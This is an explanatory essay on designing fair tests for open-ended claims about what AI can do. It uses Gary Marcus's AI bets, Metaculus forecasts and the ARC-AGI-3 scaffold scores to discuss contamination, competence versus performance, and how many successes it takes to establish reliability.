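# Designing fair tests for open-ended claims about what AI can do

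## The claims in dispute and what a fair test has to do

A capability claim states that some AI system can, or cannot, do a described kind of task. Examples are "AI can follow a film" and "no AI will ever write a large program without bugs". Companies make such claims to sell products, critics make opposite ones to challenge the companies' claims, and forecasters assign probabilities to both. Many tests of AI systems exist, but a believer and a sceptic often look at the same result and disagree about whether it bears on the claim at all. Designing a test that would settle the claim for both of them is largely a matter of defining its terms before anyone sees a score.

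One such disagreement involves Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, who endorsed ten challenges for AI at the end of 2024. On 2 September 2026 he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Two of the challenges are to follow a film that the system has not seen before and to answer questions about a new novel. Almost all forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events, expected AI to do something very similar to both soon. In December 2024 the 402 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* gave it a 99% chance before 2030, and the companion question about films also stood at 99%. By October 2025 the figure for the novel was 99.8%, from 415 forecasters, according to the list of related questions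 beside Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Marcus was reporting on one day in 2026, based on his own reading of the tasks, while the forecasters were predicting whether Metaculus would rule that a written set of conditions had been met by the end of 2029. Their predictions therefore depended on the wording of the conditions and the people applying them, as well as on AI. Metaculus users also favored Marcus to win the wager he had made on his ten challenges. In January 2025, they put his chance at 83% on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, though only 54 people had forecast.

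Some disagreement remains. Marcus's count was "approximately zero" out of ten, so he evidently thinks that the systems of September 2026 could handle neither the film nor the novel, or at most one of them. Anyone who thinks they could handle both disagrees with him about a present fact, which a forecast for 2030 would not settle. Marcus also did not say which system had failed at which task, so his count is a judgement that an opponent cannot check.

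### From one challenge to ten

The film challenge is the oldest. In 2014 Marcus proposed in *The New Yorker* what he called the comprehension challenge: a machine should watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it. Eight years later it headed a list of five. Elon Musk had announced that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind) by 2029, and at the end of May 2022 Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a bet of $100,000. Marcus complained that the term AGI was too vague to bet on and that the two of them would have to "operationalize it, in some practical terms". He adapted a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. (The sceptic's predictions and the forecasters'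 questions therefore have a common root, which makes the later gap between them more instructive.)

Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things: follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI managed three of the five, Musk would win. Within days, other people had added to the stake and the futurist Kevin Kelly had offered to host the wager (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*), but Musk never replied.

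Marcus found a willing opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that autumn. They published their terms on 30 December 2024. Under Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins if they can perform seven or fewer. Four of the original five tasks survive: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The new ones are

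- writing short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solving original puzzles in it
- writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- writing books of Pulitzer calibre, fiction and non-fiction
- writing screenplays of Oscar calibre
- making scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.

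The last three must happen with little or no human involvement. The terms also cap the cost per task and leave the verdict to a panel of judges. The clause on proofs was softened after a mathematician objected.

The bettors gave two reasons for dropping the cook. They did not want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics than to other parts of AI. The forecasters also saw the cook as a different sort of problem. In December 2024, when they had the novel and the film at 99%, Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* stood at 26%. A robot that knows recipes well may still burn the onions because it has a poor gripper, and a bet about general intelligence would have counted that as a failure of intelligence.

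If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks; if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Each man has also promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. Taken at face value, the odds make sense for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, whereas Metaculus users gave him 17%. The bettors warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

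Because Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight tasks, forecasters on the same website could be nearly certain about the novel and still favour Marcus. If AI masters only the film, the novel, the obituaries, the video games, the legal briefs, the code and the proofs, that makes seven, and Marcus wins. Brundage also needs AI to produce at least one thing of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. A reader commenting under the bet told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. On the older list, the forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five tasks before 2030. They expected Marcus to lose the wager that Musk ignored and win the one that Brundage accepted, although the two lists share four tasks. The outcome of such a bet depends heavily on the threshold and on which other tasks are included, so winning it doesn't show that someone was right about films or novels.

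The wording of the tasks changed as well.

| Task | Version of 2022 | Version of 2024 | Metaculus forecast, before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Say accurately what is going on, who the characters are and what moves them | A mainstream film not seen before, without reviews; also follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarize with no spoilers or inventions | 99% |
| Novel | Answer questions reliably, going beyond the literal text | New mainstream novels, without reviews; go beyond the text in ways clear to ordinary people | 99%, later 99.8% |
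| Cook | Competent in an arbitrary kitchen | Dropped | 26% |
| Code | More than 10,000 bug-free lines, not glued together from existing libraries | Unchanged | – |
| Proofs | Convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | Kept, later softened | 90% |

The forecasts in the last column are for later questions developed from the 2022 list. The 2022 wording doesn't require the novel to be new, so a system that answered questions about *Pride and Prejudice* well could fairly be said to have met that version. It would not have met the later version, which requires a new novel.

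### The basic ideas

Operationalization means turning a claim in ordinary words into a procedure with a defined result. The procedure can be very small. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to accurately infer the implied ending* (2021) reduced understanding stories to one question about one picture book, Jon Klassen's *I Want My Hat Back*. Readers have to work out what the bear did to the rabbit who stole his hat, because it is never stated in the text. The median guess among 195 forecasters was March 2024, and the question resolved in July 2023. Other operationalizations run to several paragraphs, such as the cooking criteria that Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* copies from Metaculus, which include twenty dishes and at least three unfamiliar kitchens. Bettors and forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for the written conditions under which a claim counts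 as true, false or void.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The picture-book test has low construct validity. Klassen published the book in 2011, and by 2023 reviewers, teachers and parents had been discussing its ending online for more than a decade. A system could name the rabbit's fate from those discussions without inferring anything from the story. Even with a new book, one correct inference would be weak evidence that a system can make such inferences about stories in general.

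A test can produce false passes and false fails. A false pass credits a system with an ability it lacks, for example when the system recites the ending from a review. A false fail misses an ability the system has. If the marker accepts only the words "the bear ate the rabbit", a system that answers that the rabbit will not be stealing any more hats scores nothing, even though it has understood the ending. Poor elicitation also causes false fails. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, tuning and attempts that testers use to get the best performance out of a system. Sceptics tend to worry about false passes and believers about false fails, so a test has to guard against both to satisfy both parties.

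The most common source of false passes in tests of reading is contamination, which means that the test material, or discussion of it, was in the system's training data. The phrase "without reading reviews" in the 2024 bet covers only what a system looks up during the test. The system may already have taken in the reviews during training, so the novel has to be newer than the training data. Mathematics contests raise the same problem. Under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one commenter thought it acceptable to give a new model a past Olympiad paper "as long as it hasn't seen the questions". That condition is reasonable but hard to check, because outsiders can seldom inspect a company's training data. They usually have to take it on trust or rely on dates.

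A closed-book control gives a partial check. The tester asks the same questions without supplying the book or film and counts how many the system still answers correctly, from memory or guesswork. Suppose a system answers 92 of 100 questions about a novel correctly with the text and 60 without it. Those 60 questions can't distinguish a system that has read the text from one that hasn't. If the system also got all 60 right with the text, it answered 32 of the other 40 correctly, or 80%, which is still a good result but lower than 92%. A careful tester would also follow up on the high closed-book score by looking for leaks or for questions that are too easy to guess.

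Whether 80% is good enough depends on how people do. A human baseline is the score of specified people on the same test under stated conditions, and without one it is easy to ask more of a machine than anyone would ask of a person. A market on Manifold, a site where people trade play money on future events, was based on Marcus's prediction about "arbitrary" proofs. Its threshold was converting at least 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to a large preprint archive in 2029. One commenter said an average mathematician with a doctorate couldn't do that. Another agreed but did not think the test was unfair, since Marcus had not claimed to be describing human abilities exactly. Both have a point. A system that failed this test might still surpass most mathematicians at the task, so failure would be evidence against "AI can convert arbitrary proofs" but hardly any evidence against "AI can do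 it as well as a mathematician".

### What makes a test fair

Each side has to say beforehand that it will accept a result that goes against it. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* copies Marcus's 2022 prediction word for word and then adds, "Judgment will be by me, not Gary Marcus." This is a sensible way to run a market, and in April 2025 traders had it at 96%, but a "yes" would not oblige Marcus to concede anything, because he never agreed to the judge. The 2024 bet does better because both men signed a statement that success at eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general, which limits Marcus's room to explain such a result away. It is useful to ask each opponent before a test what they would say if they lost. If the answer is an objection to the test, they can fix it before either of them knows the result.

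Second, a fair test must prevent either party from winning through the wording. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria", and the lists above leave room for both parties to do the same. A believer could satisfy "read a novel" with a famous one that every student guide covers, and a sceptic could defeat "arbitrary proofs" by finding one proof, out of many thousands, on which the system fails. Marcus fixed one such problem himself. The original offer to Musk would have let three unconnected programs win a bet about general intelligence, so in June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks, and he marked and dated the addition. The amendment fits the spirit of the original, but it came two years after the offer, and if Musk had accepted in 2022, he could fairly have called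 it a change of terms.

A fair test must also be able to come out either way. If "arbitrary" means every proof that anyone has published, the believer cannot win, because no finite number of successes will establish a pass. The sceptic cannot win if the test uses a story that has already been widely explained online. Opponents can check for this by describing, before the test, a plausible system that would pass and a plausible one that would fail. If they cannot think of both, they will learn nothing from the test. They also need to make sure that it will produce a verdict. In December 2016 Metaculus opened a question on whether AI would make significant progress in a 2018 contest built on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. Seventy-two people gave forecasts, with a joint estimate of 33%, but eighteen months later the question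 resolved as "Ambiguous".

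## What it means to say that an AI system can do a task

People who argue about what AI can do often use "can" in different senses. They may mean that a system has done the task at least once, or that it does the task when asked in the ordinary way. They may also mean that it would do the task if someone spent reasonable effort and money getting it to do so, or only that somebody could build a system to do it.

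A single puzzle game shows the difference between these readings. It belongs to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In July 2026, the public leaderboard for this game showed no leading model getting past the first of its six levels. OpenAI then ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings switched on, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model completed all six. According to The Decoder, one setting kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and the other summarized old material instead of cutting it off.

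| Reading of "can" | GPT-5.6 Sol and the six levels, before OpenAI's run | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Has done it | False | True |
| Does it when asked in the ordinary way | False, if the benchmark's official setup is the ordinary way | Still false on that setup |
| Would do it with reasonable effort and money | True, but nobody had shown it | True |
| Somebody could build a system to do it | True | True |

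The model was the same before and after. The last row was true from the start because the games are deterministic, so a programmer who had finished this one could write a script that replays the winning moves. The fourth reading is hardly worth disputing for such a narrow task, but it is a substantive claim about technology when the task is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Marcus did not say which reading he meant when he counted "approximately zero" solved challenges in September 2026. His bet with Brundage uses the third reading, because its terms concern what is technically feasible at modest cost. If he meant only that no system had yet demonstrated the tasks, his count could be correct even if judges applying the bet's terms that day would rule against him.

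### Competence and performance

The third reading assumes that a system can have an ability it is not showing. Psychologists make the same assumption about infants and animals, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks AI researchers to borrow their methods. He distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when someone tests it (performance).

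1. Behaviour in a test depends on competence and also on constraints that can keep a system from showing it, such as a short memory or a restricted choice of answers.
2. People and machines work under different constraints.
3. So a machine's failure where a person succeeds is evidence of missing competence only if those constraints do not explain it.

Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. A test that removes a physical constraint can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

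In an experiment, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou applied the idea to image-recognition programs that confidently gave meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle". The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "grey and white bars". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

But a believer can use this argument to excuse any failure, because there is always some other prompt or tool that nobody has tried. Firestone grants that even Nim might one day learn language under a more accommodating test. He replies that each constraint a tester removes leaves fewer excuses. In his example, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. The pictures were simple, people and networks had the same two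 answers to choose from, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

Someone who blames a model's failure on a constraint in the test should have to name the constraint and say what should happen without it. OpenAI did this when it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the loss of the model's reasoning between moves. It restored the reasoning and reported that the scores tripled. Saying only that better prompting might have helped gives no specific reason to doubt the result.

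### The conditional account

Successes can mislead too. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin think most AI researchers implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions, meaning some choice of prompt, settings and surrounding software. They object that a model may meet this definition by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers. A model that has memorized the answers to a test can likewise answer correctly without working them out.

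1. An ability shows itself over a range of cases, so one lucky success is not enough.
2. An ability survives bad conditions, so a failure in one setup does not disprove it.
3. A success counts only if the model was doing the task, and not something else that happened to produce the same output.
4. So a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task.

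They describe such an output as the model "trying", without implying that it has a will. They also propose checking that the answer changes when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stays the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first part because its answer doesn't change.

The hardest case for this account is a model that never tries. Suppose a company trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a requirement from the philosophy of action, that the model must have some course of action practically available to it that would lead to success.

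Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, testers discard outputs that were not attempts. This is a related weakness, and it matters more in a wager. If a system evades 90 questions out of 100 and gets nine of the other ten right, it has succeeded in 90% of its attempts but on only 9% of the questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of cases, but they set no minimum. Opponents therefore need to decide in advance how to count refusals and evasions, and to report both percentages.

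The practical check is also hard to apply to open-ended work. A system that writes two obituaries of the same person will use different sentences in each, although nothing relevant has changed. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may be relevant. In such cases a judge has to decide whether the output is an attempt at the task.

### What a wager has to fix

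Neither account limits the resources that can be used. "Some set of conditions" could mean a prompt that takes a minute to write or a research programme that takes ten years. Marcus and Brundage propose that each task should be feasible with, "say", a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of effort. This clause prevents a sceptic from declaring failure after one question to a chatbot, or a believer from winning with a system that would need a billion dollars to run.

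The clause leaves a good deal open. The word "say" makes its figures more a guide for the judges than a limit, and "per task" could mean a million dollars for reading novels in general or for reading one novel. The clause also doesn't limit the number of attempts. If one draft of a screenplay costs $100 in compute, the budget buys 10,000 drafts, and a person with good taste could spend the ten weeks looking for the best. The bet's rule of "little or no human involvement" doesn't settle whether choosing among drafts counts as involvement. It probably should, because finding one excellent screenplay among 10,000 is skilled work.

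Under another clause, the judges must not count a task as failed "simply because no system happens to have addressed" it, for instance because doing so would not be profitable. This prevents false fails caused by lack of interest. However, the judges may then have to rule on what a system would have done, which is difficult for tasks that nobody has documented. They may consult anyone and take months, but nobody has to spend the million dollars to find out whether a system could do the task.

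The clauses on generality rule out ten completely separate systems and any "completely bespoke system designed for a single task". They allow some tailoring, because even people don't write great screenplays without ever having seen a film. The limits matter because a collection of narrow programs, which Marcus had also ruled out in his offer to Musk, would be evidence only for the fourth reading of "can".

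Many cases fall between one general system and ten built for one task each. One model might do all ten tasks with a different scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) for each, or a company might tune ten copies of the same model. Harding and Sharadin would call each tuned copy a new model, and they are inclined to say the same of a model inside a very complex scaffold, though a customer would probably see one product.

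The ARC-AGI-3 competition for purpose-built systems has produced a borderline case of this kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the research group Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) described the group's entry at the halfway stage as a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code. The model was general, but the team had built the rest of the system for these games. Marcus and Brundage leave such cases to their judges. A stricter version of the bet could require the same trained model for every task while allowing different prompts and tools.

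The terms are less specific about tools and time. They ban reviews but leave open whether a system may run code or search the web. That choice affects what a result means. ARC Prize also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a setup where the model could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and small libraries for individual games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people ARC Prize had tested had no such help. As for time, the bet limits learning a video game to minutes or hours, but the other tasks have only the 2027 deadline, so a system that needed three weeks to follow a two-hour film could arguably pass.

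### Two scores for one model

The choice of setup made a difference of about 30 points to one of the most prominent results of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appears at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's *Results*, but that run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). (The benchmark rewards economy of moves as well as completion, so 70.3% doesn't mean that the model finished 70.3% of the games.)

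ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. Across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Its lowest score on the adapted setup, with reasoning effort set to "none", was still 96.7%. The adapted runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each against $26,000 to $50,000, so a spending cap like the one in the Marcus–Brundage bet would be no reason to prefer the lower score.

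One argument for the standard score is that every company's models are tested under the same minimal conditions, so their scores can be compared directly. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A stricter view is that the higher score does not belong to the model at all. The Next Web took this view in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold).

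The argument for the adapted score is that the standard setup imposes a performance constraint in Firestone's sense. It is like asking someone to play chess while forgetting, after every move, all their thoughts except those they wrote down. Many people would play worse, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't play chess. The adapted setup consists of features that OpenAI designed for managing long sessions in general, so it does not supply the rules of the games or the winning moves.

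The adapted score is the better measure of whether a system can do the task. The third reading is about what a system would do with reasonable effort, and using a model's own memory features takes very little effort. The higher score would have been a false pass if the setup had contained hints about the games, but ARC Prize's description gives no sign of that. The standard score is also useful, because it measures how much a model can do with only its own notes. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores, with labels.

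The scores are easy to misread unless each is labeled with its test setup. The results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but the first score comes from the official setup and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the official setup, which is a large improvement but a smaller one than the table suggests.

Testers also have to choose the settings before they see the scores. Fortune (2026) noticed that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra's score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and as 99.99% in the published announcement. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. It may have switched to a better run, since ARC Prize's figures for the adapted setup show a score of 98.6% at the maximum level of effort and 99.9% at a lower one. The switch hardly mattered here, but it would have decided a bet with a threshold of 99%.

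### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One success is enough to prove that a system has done a task if the material was new to the system, no person supplied the answer, and the judges were right that it succeeded. If the run also stayed within the agreed budget, it is strong evidence for the third reading, although a single run may be a fluke and does not show how often the system would succeed again.

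A failure proves less than a pass, because its weight as evidence depends on how well the testers elicited the ability. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and *e* the probability that the testers' methods would bring the ability out if it were there. Assume that a system without the ability never passes. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is *p*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *pe*). If *p* is 0.5, a failure under thorough elicitation (*e* = 0.9) lowers the probability to about 9%. A failure under careless elicitation (*e* = 0.3) lowers it only to about 41%, so someone who believed the system had the ability could reasonably still believe it.

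Estimating *e* is difficult, but there are warning signs. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Such a mismatch is a good reason to check the setup, but it doesn't prove the setup is at fault, because abilities in machines do not cluster as they do in people. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports a similar argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that someone who sees a person do one intellectually demanding thing may assume the person can do many others, but cannot safely assume the same of a machine.

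Brooks's argument also limits what anyone can infer from the 100%. The score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra has mastered the games in the test, but the bet between Marcus and Brundage requires "almost any new video game". ARC Prize itself notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus took a similar line on the earlier model in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he called the result impressive and said that the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

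A sceptic who wants a failure to count as evidence that the system can't do the task should let the believer choose the prompts, settings and tools, within the agreed budget and without seeing the test material. The believer can then hardly blame the setup if the system still fails.

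## How many successes it takes to show that a system does something reliably

Even when the believer has chosen the setup, the two sides still have to agree on how many successes to require. Marcus and Brundage's bet on the ten tasks doesn't specify a number. A reader complained in the comments under its terms that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke, and that the bet seemed "open to cherry picking".

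To say that a system does something "reliably" is to make a claim about its failure rate, so the opponents need to agree on the highest failure rate they will tolerate and the population of cases it applies to. After that, working out how many successes are needed is mostly arithmetic.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a perfect score rules out every value of *p* that would have given it less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

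*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 patients.

Twenty successes out of 20 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 60 out of 60 with a rate of up to 4.9%. Bringing this upper bound below 1%, a limit in Metaculus' cooking criteria, takes 299 successes and no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of AI models. No finite number of trials brings the bound to zero, which is one reason testing alone cannot show that a large program has no bugs.

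The probability that the failure rate is below the 95% bound depends partly on what someone believed before the test, so it need not be 95%. A sceptic might start out thinking that a system is four times as likely to fail 5% of the time as 1% of the time. A system with a 5% failure rate would get 60 out of 60 in 4.6% of tests, and one with a 1% rate would in 54.7%, so a perfect score is about 12 times as likely at the lower rate. After seeing a perfect score, the sceptic should think the 1% rate is about three times as likely as the 5% rate. Someone who started at 100 to one in favour of the 5% rate should still think it more likely.

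Ordinary error bars are no help with a perfect score. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is zero when *s* is 100%, as if 20 successes had removed all doubt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder form of the problem in less extreme results. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. (Reports should also mention whether an interval has one limit or two. A two-sided exact 95% interval for 20 out of 20 allows a failure rate of 16.8%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.)

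### Choosing a pass mark

A system that fails 5% of the time will get a perfect score on 20 trials in 36% of tests. Requiring 60 out of 60 cuts that false-pass rate to 4.6%. However, a system that fails only 1% of the time then has a 45% chance of failing at least once, so a believer with a very good system could easily lose.

Armies and their suppliers have long had the same problem, because testing every item in a shipment is impractical. The supplier does not want the army to reject good shipments, and the army does not want to accept bad ones. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the American military's tables for such decisions to the Second World War. Both parties must agree on an acceptable level of quality before they use the tables.

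In a dispute about AI, the believer is in the supplier's position and the sceptic in the army's. They could proceed as follows.

1. The sceptic names a failure rate that would make the system unreliable, say 5%.
2. The believer names a failure rate that would make it reliable, say 1%.
3. Each of them says how large a risk of losing wrongly they will bear.
4. They look for the smallest number of trials *n*, and number of permitted failures *c*, that keeps both risks within those limits.

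The fourth step uses the binomial formula. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the probability that a system with failure rate *p* passes as the sum, for *d* from 0 to *c*, of *n*!/(*d*!(*n* − *d*)!) × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*). The equations have no simple solution, but a computer can quickly search for suitable values of *n* and *c*.

| Trials | Failures permitted | False pass: system that fails 5% of the time passes | False fail: system that fails 1% of the time does not pass |
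|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.6% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

If each side will bear a risk of 5%, they need 181 trials with at most four failures. If the believer will accept 7%, 153 trials with at most three failures are enough. Permitting failures doesn't increase the sceptic's risk as long as the number of trials rises with it. Without the extra trials, that risk would rise a great deal. In a NIST example that permits three failures in 52 trials, a product with 5% defects passes 74% of the time.

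A system that fails 3% of the time would pass the 153-trial test in about a third of cases. This is tolerable because neither opponent had said that such a system must pass or must fail. Narrowing the gap between the two rates requires many more trials. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, with a 5% risk to each side, takes about 3,100 trials, with up to 22 failures allowed. Widening the gap reduces the number of trials enough to make the test practical even for hardware. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a guide for US defence testers, gives a plan of 86 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed, that separates a success rate of 90% from one of 80% at a 10% risk to each side.

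All these figures assume that the marking is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on customer-service tasks but left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them. If the answer key wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as failures, a flawless system will score below 60 out of 60 in 45% of tests. Opponents who want to check a failure rate near 1% should therefore have someone review every apparent failure and a random share of the apparent successes. The reviewer shouldn't know which side the review would help.

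### Many questions about one book

The independence assumption fails most often when a test puts many trials into a few settings. Suppose a robot cooks 20 dishes in each of three unfamiliar kitchens and all 60 succeed. If the dishes were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.9%. But an induction hob or a badly lit counter might make the robot fail on every dish in a kitchen, and the test sampled only three kitchens. If those three were drawn at random, the upper bound on the share of kitchens where the robot would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

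The more strongly failures cluster within a kitchen, the less separate evidence the 60 dishes provide. Statisticians express this clustering as a correlation *ρ*. With *m* trials in each setting, *n* trials in total are worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is zero, the 60 dishes count as 60, and if it is 1 they count as three. A fairly modest *ρ* of 0.2 reduces them to about 12.5. If no dish fails, the results don't vary and *ρ* can't be estimated from them, so a sceptic can reasonably insist on counting kitchens instead of dishes.

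A novel also counts as a setting, so a system that correctly answers 100 questions about one novel has shown that it can handle that novel. This is only one success out of one as evidence about novels in general, which leaves a bound of 95% on the failure rate. The system might have trouble with shifting narrators, for example, and this book might have only one narrator. Getting the bound below 20% takes 14 novels, below 10% takes 29, and below 5% takes 59, with the system passing on every one. The opponents would also have to define passing, for instance as 90 correct answers out of 100. With a budget of 300 questions, it is usually much better to ask five about each of 60 novels than 300 about one.

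*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much related questions increase the uncertainty in AI scores on reading tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent. It rose to 1.34, about three times as much, when the calculation allowed for questions about the same passage. The questions therefore gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by just 10%, so testers have to calculate it for each test.

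Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, starts from the square of the ordinary standard error. For every pair of questions about the same passage, it multiplies the two scores' distances from the average, then sums the products, divides by *n*² and adds the result. If questions about a passage tend to go well or badly together, most products are positive and the standard error grows. The formula works well only with many passages. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group performed properly. Like the ordinary formula, it gives zero for a system with a perfect score, so the count of settings is a safer guide in that case. BSI's industrial standard *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* similarly advises inspectors to count an item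 simply as good or bad when one fault in it may share a cause with others.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site Executive Gov. Testers no longer have to program clustered standard errors themselves, since *evalci* (2026) describes free software that uses decades-old methods to compute them from a table of questions and scores.

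### What "arbitrary" should mean

A claim about "arbitrary" kitchens or proofs becomes testable if "arbitrary" means drawn at random from a population that both sides have agreed on. The two sides write a numbered list, such as all novels that certain publishers bring out in a given month. Once the list is final, they use a public lottery or a similar source of random numbers to pick the test cases. Neither side can steer the sample, and the bounds above apply to the whole list.

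The results apply only to the group that was sampled. If only people with large, tidy kitchens volunteer, a random draw from the volunteers supports a claim only about large, tidy kitchens. The opponents also need a rule for replacing a household that withdraws, such as taking the next number, because otherwise someone will choose the replacement.

NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the luck of which questions the testers picked. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the underlying work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), some pairs of models differed significantly in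 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about arbitrary novels concerns generalized accuracy, so a sceptic can fairly insist on the wider error bars.

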